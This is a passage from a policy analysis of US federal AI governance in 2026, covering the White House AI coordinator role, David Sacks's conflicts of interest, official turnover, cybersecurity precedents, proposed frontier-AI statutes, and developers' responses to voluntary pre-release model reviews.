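This arrangement helps Clayton more than it would have helped Sacks, because a director of national intelligence is well placed to ask the NSA for its assessments. But outside researchers cannot check a secret benchmark.

CAISI also gets help from the industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests it built with the center to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. Meta, which signed the September accord, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. The government therefore depends partly on a developer's affiliate to learn what developers' models can do, though this does not make the tests unreliable, especially if other researchers can examine them.

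### Who will read the auditors' reports

The published terms of the September accord give no government official the right to read the reports that auditors will send to each company's independent directors. Nearly six weeks after the signing, ABC News noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

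Clayton could ask the companies for copies of the reports, and a refusal would be informative. The FTC could demand them from a company it was investigating. The 3 December dates would be a natural time to settle the question, because companies have yet to sign many of the contracts that will determine whom the auditors may talk to. Some developers now let outside assessors work inside the company, but those assessors don't work for the government either.

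Someone in the government would also have to understand the reports. CAISI's staff are the obvious readers, but nobody has assigned them the job. Each report would come from an auditor that the company chose and paid. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that all safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. It proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. Such a clearinghouse would reduce an auditor's incentive to please the client, though it could not make a reluctant company open its records.

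### David Sacks's outside interests

Sacks came to the job with knowledge of the industry and a large financial stake in it. The White House hired him as a special government employee, a status for temporary experts that federal law limits to 130 days of service in any 365. Unlike regular officials, these employees may still be paid by a private employer for time they spend on government work, so Sacks remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

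The limit allows about two and a half days of work a week over a year. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks to account for his time. They noted in their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025) that the administration was on its 167th business day. Under the ethics office's guidance, any day with more than trivial work counts, so Sacks would have passed the limit unless he had taken at least 37 of those days off. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. No public record shows how many days he worked, so the question is fair, but the letter does not prove a violation.

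David Sacks left the post in March 2026, when his 130 days had run out (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). If the official count is right, the main White House official on AI worked on the subject about half the time.

Sacks's investments drew more criticism than his hours. A criminal statute bars federal officials from taking part in particular matters that affect their finances, unless the official who appointed them grants a waiver after finding that the interest is too small to affect their integrity. The White House gave Sacks a waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and later another for AI. Warren challenged the cryptocurrency waiver in a letter to the ethics office, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

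Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that Sacks sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* calls on him to resign and cites the New York Times' count of at least 449 such investments. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, compared what she called his "sham ethics waivers" to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Fortune (2025) notes that the Times also found he had made recommendations at odds with national security advice.

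Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings, that the job had cost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. His claim about losing money is more believable because Congress lets regular officials postpone capital gains tax on assets they must sell, but excludes special government employees. His claim about the ethics office is weaker because the White House grants such waivers and normally only consults that office.

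The number of Sacks's investments is a poor measure of his conflict of interest. By 2025 most software start-ups could claim some tie to AI, and he had sold his stakes in two developers that later signed the accord. His remaining holdings gave him an interest in cheap, widely available AI and light regulation, which he might have favored anyway. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks's policies, told NPR that he worried less about the conflicts than about Sacks's judgment.

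Sacks remained influential after he left his job as AI czar. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that he and industry leaders warned Trump that a 90-day review of new models would be too slow, and that Trump weakened the plan. Because Sacks no longer held the job, he had no official duty as AI czar to recuse himself from that dispute. A White House spokesman told Axios that Trump has always listened to a variety of experts and that his openness to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

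The president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs, is now writing the task force's study of AI risk. In July, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, counted 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or investors with significant AI interests. They include Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted the September accord and will help advise the government on whether companies like his need closer supervision.

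### Expertise and independence

A coordinator cannot avoid conflicts of interest by refusing to hire anyone from the industry, because frontier models are so expensive that few people outside the developers have trained or closely examined one. In 2024 the Commerce Department's testing center chose Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. Someone with that background knows which tests a company could have run and which excuses for skipping them are weak, but may also have friends at the companies under review or own shares in them.

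Independent experts are hard to recruit on government salaries. Federal pay for most technical staff stops at about $200,000 a year, while the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. At $1.5 million each, hiring six people would leave almost nothing in CAISI's budget for computing.

Asking former employees to step aside from cases about their old company would not be enough, because the six signatories compete with each other. A former Anthropic researcher who still held Anthropic shares could gain when the government found fault with OpenAI. Selling the shares would remove that conflict, and full-time officials can postpone the tax on the sale. A coordinator who offered technical experts full-time jobs on condition that they sold their shares would lose some who preferred Sacks's arrangement, but could let the rest test any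 company's models.

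## Turnover, abolished posts and what a statute adds

An expert who sells shares to join a White House team also risks the team not lasting long. Trump created the AI task force by announcement and could close it the same way, without asking Congress.

### Why influence ends with the president's attention

Department heads comply with a coordinator's unwelcome requests mainly because they expect to lose if the dispute reaches the president. Suppose a cabinet secretary thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the president would hear the dispute, and an 80 percent chance that he would then back the coordinator. Refusing carries a 40 percent risk of defeat. If a war takes up the president's time and the chance of a hearing drops to 10 percent, the risk falls to 8 percent. The secretary then has little reason to give way, even though the coordinator has the same title and staff.

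A developer deciding how seriously to take Clayton's requests has to make a similar guess.

A coordinator who resigns also leaves little behind except a list of requests, which the successor may not want to pursue. Carmakers, by contrast, still have to obey the EPA's rules after the agency's head resigns.

### How long coordinators last

Twelve coordinators, including the best-known names in AI policy, served for a median of 15 months.

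| Coordinator | Subject | Period | Months | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Love | Energy | July to December 1973 | 5 | Resigned in frustration |
| John Koskinen | Year 2000 problem | March 1998 to spring 2000 | 24 | The danger had passed |
| Tom Ridge | Homeland security | October 2001 to January 2003 | 15 | Became head of a new department |
| Carol Browner | Energy and climate | January 2009 to early 2011 | 25 | Left after the climate bill failed |
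| Howard Schmidt | Cybersecurity | January 2010 to May 2012 | 28 | Retired |
| Michael Daniel | Cybersecurity | June 2012 to January 2017 | 55 | Obama's term ended |
| Ron Klain | Ebola | October 2014 to February 2015 | 4 | The danger to Americans had faded |
| Rob Joyce | Cybersecurity | March 2017 to May 2018 | 14 | Returned to the NSA |
| Lynne Parker | AI research | January 2021 to August 2022 | 19 | Returned to her university |
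| Bruce Reed | AI | October 2023 to January 2025 | 15 | Biden's term ended |
| David Sacks | AI and crypto | January 2025 to March 2026 | 14 | His 130 working days ran out |
| Susie Wiles | AI, informally | March to November 2026 | 8 | Trump replaced her as chief of staff |

The median stays the same without Wiles, who never had the title, and Parker, whose office Congress had created. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, and some of the short tenures are no cause for concern. Koskinen and Klain, for example, left because the work was done. But only Daniel and Reed stayed until their president left office.

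Fifteen months is about as long as it takes to finish one rule. The agencies issued the final car emissions rule a little over 14 months after Barack Obama took office. Fifteen months after Joe Biden ordered AI developers to report on large training runs, the Commerce Department still had not finished its permanent rule. A typical coordinator who started a rule on the first day would leave about when companies had to begin complying with it.

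Kathryn Dunn Tenpas, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, tracks turnover in several dozen of the most influential White House staff posts under each president since Ronald Reagan. She counts each post once, however many people pass through it. By the end of Trump's first term, 92 percent of those posts had changed hands. First-term turnover under the five presidents before him ranged from 63 percent under George W. Bush to 78 percent under Reagan and averaged about 70 percent.

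If people leave at a steady rate, turnover of 70 percent over four years implies a median tenure of about 28 months, and turnover of 92 percent implies about 13 months. The coordinators' median of 15 months is therefore short for White House staff in general but ordinary for staff who worked for Trump.

### The departures of 2026

Sacks told Bloomberg Television on 26 March 2026 that his time was up and promised to keep promoting the AI policy framework that Trump had released the week before, Bose reported for Reuters. The coordinator therefore left just as work to turn the framework into law was beginning. His colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council took over their campaign to override state AI laws.

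Nobody held the title for 192 days, until Trump named Clayton. Wiles filled much of the gap. Her influence came from running the White House staff and having the president's ear. Trump's June order on new models also gave her a specific formal role in designating which models the government would cover, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

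On 6 November, three days after Republicans lost control of Congress, Trump announced that Stephen Miller, a deputy chief of staff, would replace Wiles from the following Monday (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Miller presumably inherited her formal task under the June order, but her working relationships with the departments did not automatically pass to him.

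The next person to go was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was running the working group on the September accord with Clayton. *National cyber director Sean Cairncross* (2026), a May profile, quotes a former national security official who said that the White House's top priorities went through his office "because Susie Wiles trusts Sean so much". He was on his way out ten days after Wiles left her job. Accounts of the reason differ, though both could be true. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that he wanted to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate in January. Matishak (2026) wrote in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Miller had reportedly pushed for the departure, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials.

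Trump then gave the cyber job to Clayton as well, until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Clayton had been sworn in as intelligence director on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), so he took on three national jobs in less than 16 weeks. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) describes him spending the morning of 22 November on three television programs, explaining a series of computer outages. The cyber work left him less time for AI.

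Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, found former officials divided over the effect. One thought the extra job could give Clayton more influence over cybersecurity decisions. A CISA official expected the administration to "cede the narrative back to the companies". The job did bring Clayton a concrete gain, because the three CAISI officials due to move to the White House were to answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, and Clayton now holds Cairncross's post until Davies takes over.

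The upheaval also didn't stop the task force, which met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them. But The Information described the White House as still trying to fill a "void" on AI and cyber policy after Wiles left. The companies made their promises to an official whose superior had been in the job for less than four weeks.

### Cybersecurity before and after a statute

Cybersecurity is the closest thing to an experiment on what a statute adds, because the White House had a coordinator whose post had no statutory basis, then no coordinator, then a director whose office Congress had created.

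Obama announced the post of cybersecurity coordinator in May 2009 and took nearly seven months to fill it with Howard Schmidt, a former security chief at Microsoft. Schmidt and his successor, Michael Daniel, worked on the National Security Council staff and had no power over companies. While Daniel held the post, Obama issued an executive order in 2013 and a directive in 2016. The order led NIST to write a voluntary cybersecurity framework that many companies adopted, and the directive set out which agency does what after a serious attack.

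John Bolton became Trump's national security adviser in April 2018. Joyce, the third coordinator, was already returning to the National Security Agency, and in May the council's staff abolished his post, saying two other senior officials already covered the work. Bolton did not need permission from anyone outside the White House to eliminate the post.

The work continued. The administration published a national cyber strategy four months later, and that November Congress created CISA to protect civilian networks. But GAO reported in *Clarity of Leadership Urgently Needed to Fully Implement the National Strategy* (2020) that it was unclear which official was responsible for carrying out the strategy, and it suggested that Congress create a leadership post in the White House. When investigators discovered in December 2020 that Russian hackers had entered federal networks through software made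 by SolarWinds, agencies organized their response under Daniel's procedure in the 2016 directive, although he and his post were both gone.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators, officials and private experts that Congress set up in 2018, argued for a statutory office in its March 2020 report. It said the government needed a leader whose post did not depend on the preferences of each president or national security adviser. It wanted Senate confirmation so that the leader would answer to Congress, and it preferred a small White House office to a new department, which would have taken years to build.

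Congress created the National Cyber Director on 1 January 2021, in the same defense act that set up the National AI Initiative Office. The director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and coordinates how agencies carry out the national strategy. The director reviews agencies' cybersecurity budgets and tells agency heads whether they fit the strategy, but cannot block them, so this power is weaker than the drug czar's power to certify budgets. Congress capped the director's staff at 75. It also stated that the law left every agency's existing authority unchanged, and it gave the director no power over private companies.

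The new office started slowly. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, became the first director in July 2021, but Congress did not provide substantial funding, $21 million, until that November. Inglis stayed 19 months, his successor Harry Coker 13 and Cairncross 15, for a median tenure of 15 months. The need for Senate confirmation created gaps, and the office had no confirmed director for about 23 of its first 71 months.

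Inglis and Coker held a statutory office and had decades of experience in intelligence and security, but *National cyber director Sean Cairncross* reports that both struggled at times for influence because Biden relied on a cyber team at his National Security Council. Anne Neuberger led that team in a post that no statute had created. Cairncross had no formal cybersecurity experience before his nomination, but he had Wiles's trust. The three cases suggest that the law secured the office's place in government, while the president and the chief of staff still decided whom to listen to.

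Trump's June order showed that the title guaranteed little, even under Cairncross. According to CSIS, the order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity and gave the cyber director's office only a consulting role. Sabin notes that the office has shrunk during Trump's second term. In May, one of its senior policy officials was preparing to leave, according to PYMNTS's *White House Cyber Policy Official Plans Exit*.

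In February 2024, GAO concluded that the White House's 2023 national cybersecurity strategy did not include ways to measure its results or estimates of what most of it would cost. The director's staff replied that good measures of outcomes did not yet exist in cybersecurity. The strategy's proposal most likely to change how companies behave was to make software companies liable for selling insecure products. That required a new law, which Congress did not pass.

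The statute did make a difference in November 2026. Bolton could abolish the coordinator's post in 2018 without consulting anyone, but Trump could not abolish the director's, and he had an incentive to choose a successor while his party still controlled the Senate. He first named Davies acting director, then nominated her for the permanent job. A 1998 act on vacancies generally bars a nominee from outside an office from leading it while the Senate considers the nomination, which is probably why Clayton became acting director and Davies became his adviser.

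Unlike Sacks, a Senate-confirmed AI coordinator could also receive delegated presidential powers, but someone would still have to persuade the president to delegate them.

### What Tom Ridge could do as adviser and as secretary

Tom Ridge tried to coordinate homeland security first without a statute and then with one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush brought Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, into the White House to do the job. Ridge had an executive order, a West Wing office and a president who spoke often about the issue. In his first months he proposed merging several border agencies, but the departments that ran them objected and the proposal stalled. When the government introduced color-coded terrorism alerts in March 2002, Bush let the attorney general decide the alert level, in consultation with Ridge.

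Bush opposed creating a homeland security department until June 2002. Congress passed the Homeland Security Act that November, combining 22 agencies with about 170,000 employees, and Ridge became the first secretary in January 2003. By March the department had put customs officers, immigration inspectors and the Border Patrol into one agency, much as Ridge had proposed as an adviser.

Ridge's new legal authority doesn't fully explain the merger, because by then Bush and Congress also wanted it. The FBI and CIA stayed outside the new department, and GAO put the department's creation on its list of the government's highest-risk projects.

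In 2006 Congress extended the department's power to companies by letting it set security standards for chemical plants that terrorists might attack. Inspectors visited thousands of sites under that law. Statutory authority can also lapse, though only if Congress allows it. Congress let this authority expire in July 2023, and inspections stopped.

### What Congress could create for AI

Few of the 2026 proposals would make Clayton's post permanent. Most would give an agency power over developers and leave the White House job as it is.

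Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft Great American AI Act in June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes what appears to be the same draft. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

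Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would put frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. She argued in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her argument, made in August, is stronger now that the intelligence chief coordinates AI policy. A civilian agency would have to answer public requests for its records, while the task force can probably refuse them.

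Some senators would rather use the FTC. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports a measure that would have the commission enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* describes a similar bill on how companies build the largest models. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader framework on catastrophic risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She would normally become the committee's chair in January, which gives her plan practical weight.

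Another possibility is a private regulator that the government supervises. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in July that independent experts test models for an industry-funded standards body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the administration was considering something similar. Such a regulator, like the self-regulatory body that Vinh Nguyen expects, would need a statute to keep developers from leaving.

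The most detailed plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would cover only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework that met minimum federal standards. A permanent team of government examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would check whether each developer was following the standards and whether its framework was good enough. Private auditors could help later. In the plan's last phase, the developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government another. Under the September accord, the companies can apparently choose all of their evaluators.

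The plan would also give senior officials named in the statute emergency power to order a developer to stop training or using a model, or to recall it. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension.

In October the group added a proposal that companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported it while Clayton's task force was getting started. The group's August plan had asked for confidential quarterly reports, notice of major changes within four business days, and auditable figures on how closely people supervise the work. The disclosures are meant to warn regulators if AI speeds up AI research so much that their standards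 go out of date between reviews.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei asks Congress to require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside tests and host evaluators on their premises. The government could block training it judged too dangerous. After building a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one, so that evaluators could look for problems the new model might pass on. Amodei does not want a general pause.

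Anthropic's own draft bill is milder than that essay. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected on 19 October to the bill's safety standards, its provisions for checking compliance and its effect on state laws. The group's plan would let states regulate beyond the federal minimum. The group distrusts promises because it says each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around its own ..." over the past two years (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*). That is an advocate's summary, but nothing in federal law would have stopped the developers from doing this.

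### The case against a federal AI regulator

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the idea academic support in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors.

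American aviation supports Stigler's theory. In 1938 Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly where and at what price. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled interstate service and granted none. Alfred Kahn, later Jimmy Carter's inflation adviser, helped dismantle the system as the board's chairman.

Compliance costs could protect established AI developers in the same way. Suppose audits, examinations and reports cost each developer $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. A start-up that spent $100 million a year on training, just enough to be covered by Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, would have to raise another $50 million, half its training budget. Exempting small companies would not remove this barrier, because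 they would face it once they became serious competitors.

Regulatory capture explains some of these proposals better than others. A bill that applied only to enormous disasters and overrode stricter state laws would suit the leading developers. A compulsory wait after each large advance would burden them most, since they would be making the advances. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares without ending safety regulation, which the Federal Aviation Administration still carries out. The danger of capture is greatest where a regulator decides who may build a model, as it could under Amodei's plan, and smaller where it checks how carefully developers build one.

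Sacks also holds that developers are responsible for safety and do not need anyone's permission to slow down. One argument for that view is that a developer understands its own models far better than CAISI's small staff can. Another is that an official who approves a model on thin evidence gives its maker someone else to blame if something goes wrong. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, describes a similar argument, that the labs can police themselves, as the administration's usual defense.

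This argument is strongest for risks that fall on the developer and its customers. It is weaker for a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, where most of the victims would be strangers and the damage could exceed what the company could pay. It also assumes that a company can be cautious on its own while its rivals race.

Opponents can also point to how fast the technology changes. Congress created the National AI Initiative Office less than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and gave it no duties concerning frontier models. A threshold based on computing power may become just as outdated, as Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The group proposes that regulators revise the threshold regularly and that the scheme end after nine years unless Congress renews it.

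Both opponents and supporters of regulation have criticized leaving these decisions to officials' discretion. In August, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, complained to Fortune about a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants binding rules, similarly complained in its August plan that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If these critics are right, officials were already steering developers without a new law, through powers such as export controls, but companies could not know in advance what officials would accept. Under a statute, a developer would at least know the rules and be able to challenge them.

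Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents can probably dismiss the head of any AI agency that Congress creates, even if the agency copied the Federal Reserve's methods of examining banks. A president who disliked the agency could appoint a head who did nothing, or let its staff leave, as staff have left the cyber director's office.

Congress can reduce that risk by giving the companies legal duties that apply whether or not an official is interested. For example, a law could require developers to report serious incidents to the government and keep the evidence. The government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty for a violation of federal law, which is longer than a presidential term. A developer that hid an accident because one administration was not checking could still be penalized under the next.

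## How frontier developers respond

Until Congress enacts duties like these, each developer decides for itself how to respond to a coordinator. Since 2024 they have responded in at least seven ways, often several at once.

| Response | Case | Effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and comply | OpenAI and Anthropic let Commerce Department testers try their new models, from August 2024 | OpenAI quickly fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent |
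| Sign and comply in part | xAI promised a finished safety framework by May 2025 | It published one about three months late |
| Go to the president | The heads of Meta and xAI spoke to Trump before he dropped an AI order, May 2026 | A voluntary review of 30 days instead of 90 |
| Sue | Anthropic took the Pentagon to court, March 2026 | Anthropic kept its two limits on military use |
| Spend on politics | Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favors AI regulation, February 2026 | None directly |
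| Act first | Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, April 2026 | Fewer people could misuse the model |
| Ask for binding rules | OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, June 2026 | None yet |

Partial compliance is the hardest response for a coordinator to handle because the company never openly refuses. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI and other developers agreed to publish safety frameworks by the following February. On 10 February 2025, xAI posted a draft that covered only unspecified future models and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published its framework in August, and nobody penalized it for the delay.

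When developers sue, they usually challenge laws or formal orders, because a coordinator's request gives a court little to overturn. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law on discrimination by AI systems.

### Acting before the government asks

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company gave access only to selected partners, including large technology companies and banks. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. On 2 June, Anthropic gave another 150 organizations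 access.

No White House official had asked for that restriction, so it is not evidence of steering. Anthropic influenced officials more than they influenced it, because its announcement persuaded them that they needed a process for reviewing such models. The company may also have had commercial reasons to start with a few large customers.

The government did affect who got the model next. According to PPC Land (2026), which cites CNBC, Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, and the two sides reached an agreement by 1 June. People familiar with the talks said the administration opposed sharing the model widely with other governments because it wanted to stay ahead in AI. Anthropic seems to have waited for permission, but it is not clear that keeping an ally's experts away from a model makes anyone safer.

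### The ceremony Trump canceled

By mid-May, officials had drafted an executive order that would let the government examine the strongest models for up to 90 days before release, though companies could decline. On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon.

Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who had left the AI czar's job in March, spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The White House called off the ceremony for the order about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

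Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks had called on Thursday morning without other officials' knowledge. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and help China. He had no official role in the decision by then, but he could still reach the president. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* adds that the objectors had allies on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

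The industry was split over the order. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor's source. OpenAI and Anthropic were already used to government testing, whereas xAI had signed its first access agreement only that month. A long review would also have hurt any company trying to catch up with the leaders.

Some of the objections were specific. One industry source asked Axios why the Treasury would lead the search for software flaws when other agencies had more experience with them. The same source worried that companies might be unable to share a model with allied governments' testers while Washington was reviewing it. A coordinator could have settled these problems with the agencies in advance, but Trump had not yet replaced Sacks.

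Others on the right wanted a stricter order. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing compulsory. Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that the administration had no reliable way to settle such disagreements, so policy depended on whoever had spoken to Trump last. They say its AI policy can go no further than voluntary cooperation, since the administration could not agree even on a review that companies could refuse.

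That was a little pessimistic, because Trump signed a revised order twelve days later.

### What the June order does

Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. All of its instructions are to officials.

| Who must act | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity agency CISA | Speed up the defense of civilian agencies' networks and help hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools | 2 July |
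| Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Set up a clearinghouse, with companies that volunteer, to find software flaws and distribute fixes | 2 July |
| Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Create a secret test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary process for reviewing the strongest ones | 1 August |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force | 1 August |
| Attorney general | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | No date |

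If the NSA's director decides that a model is a "covered frontier model", its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The company and officials then choose those partners together, so that organizations such as banks or utilities can repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

Under the order's text, the access period runs up to the model's release to trusted partners. Press accounts usually describe it as the 30 days before public release, which could come much later. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered one day's access would be within the order's terms. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of models before release.

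*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions of the order. The final figure was a compromise between the original 90 days and the 14 that some in the industry had wanted. The other notable change added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies consult. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at BGR, judged that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed".

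Cooksey is right about the structure of the order, but the shorter review period matters to anyone running the reviews. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite three months in which developers released six models. If all six had qualified for the full period, reviewers would have had about six models at a time under a 90-day limit, two under a 30-day limit and one under a 14-day limit. Because the government's staff is small, a shorter review could be more thorough, provided the testers had enough time to study each model.

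Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction but told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. A company could legally refuse the review, but it might still worry about how officials would treat it afterward.

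The order made an existing practice more formal. On 5 May, before the order, the Commerce Department announced agreements with several developers for pre-release access to their models, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). PPC Land names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No public record shows that a developer tested a model longer, repaired it or held it back because of the order, which is the evidence needed to show that the order steered a company.

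### A framework the companies could not photograph

Officials finalized the review process by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They presented it on 4 August to a group that included those companies' rivals, and decided not to publish it. Microsoft also attended the presentation, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

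Isenstadt and Curi found that companies could not scan or photograph the final text and were relying on memory. A company cannot easily train staff to follow rules it has seen only once, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has followed them. The final text also had no process for reporting incidents to the public. Companies had sent back changes to the draft, but Isenstadt and Curi do not establish that this caused the omission.

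According to Isenstadt and Curi, the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. It does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities or national security risks that make a model eligible. Officials also wrote that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The exclusion removes a burden from companies that publish models, as Meta and Nvidia have done. But early review is especially valuable for open models, because developers cannot recall the weights once others have copied them.

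Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the process was never meant for open models from China such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. That is a fair point about Chinese developers, who would probably refuse an NSA review, but it does not justify letting an American company skip one.

The government has not published a list of participants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped shape the process, but commenting on a draft does not show that a company has handed over a model. The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework's text was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models it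 covered and who could read it, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

Conner calls the process a de facto licensing system, much as Sacks had warned. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions said that developers were joining to stay in the government's "good graces". Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expected leading developers to take part partly to head off stricter regulation, PPC Land reports. Officials can therefore influence companies that care about their opinion. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted in the PPC Land article, sees a weakness in that careless companies can stay away without consequences while careful ones volunteer.

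### What the six companies already had

The September accord is a better test of whether the coordinator can steer developers than the June order, because its six signatories made public promises with dates. All of them agreed to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. How much of this was new depends on what they already had in place before 29 September.

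| Company | Internal controls | Team that checks them | Outside evaluators | Board oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Safety Advisory Group | METR, Apollo Research and government testers | Independent safety committee, able to delay releases |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | A responsible scaling officer and staff who challenge its safety claims | METR and government testers | Full board, partly chosen by an outside trust |
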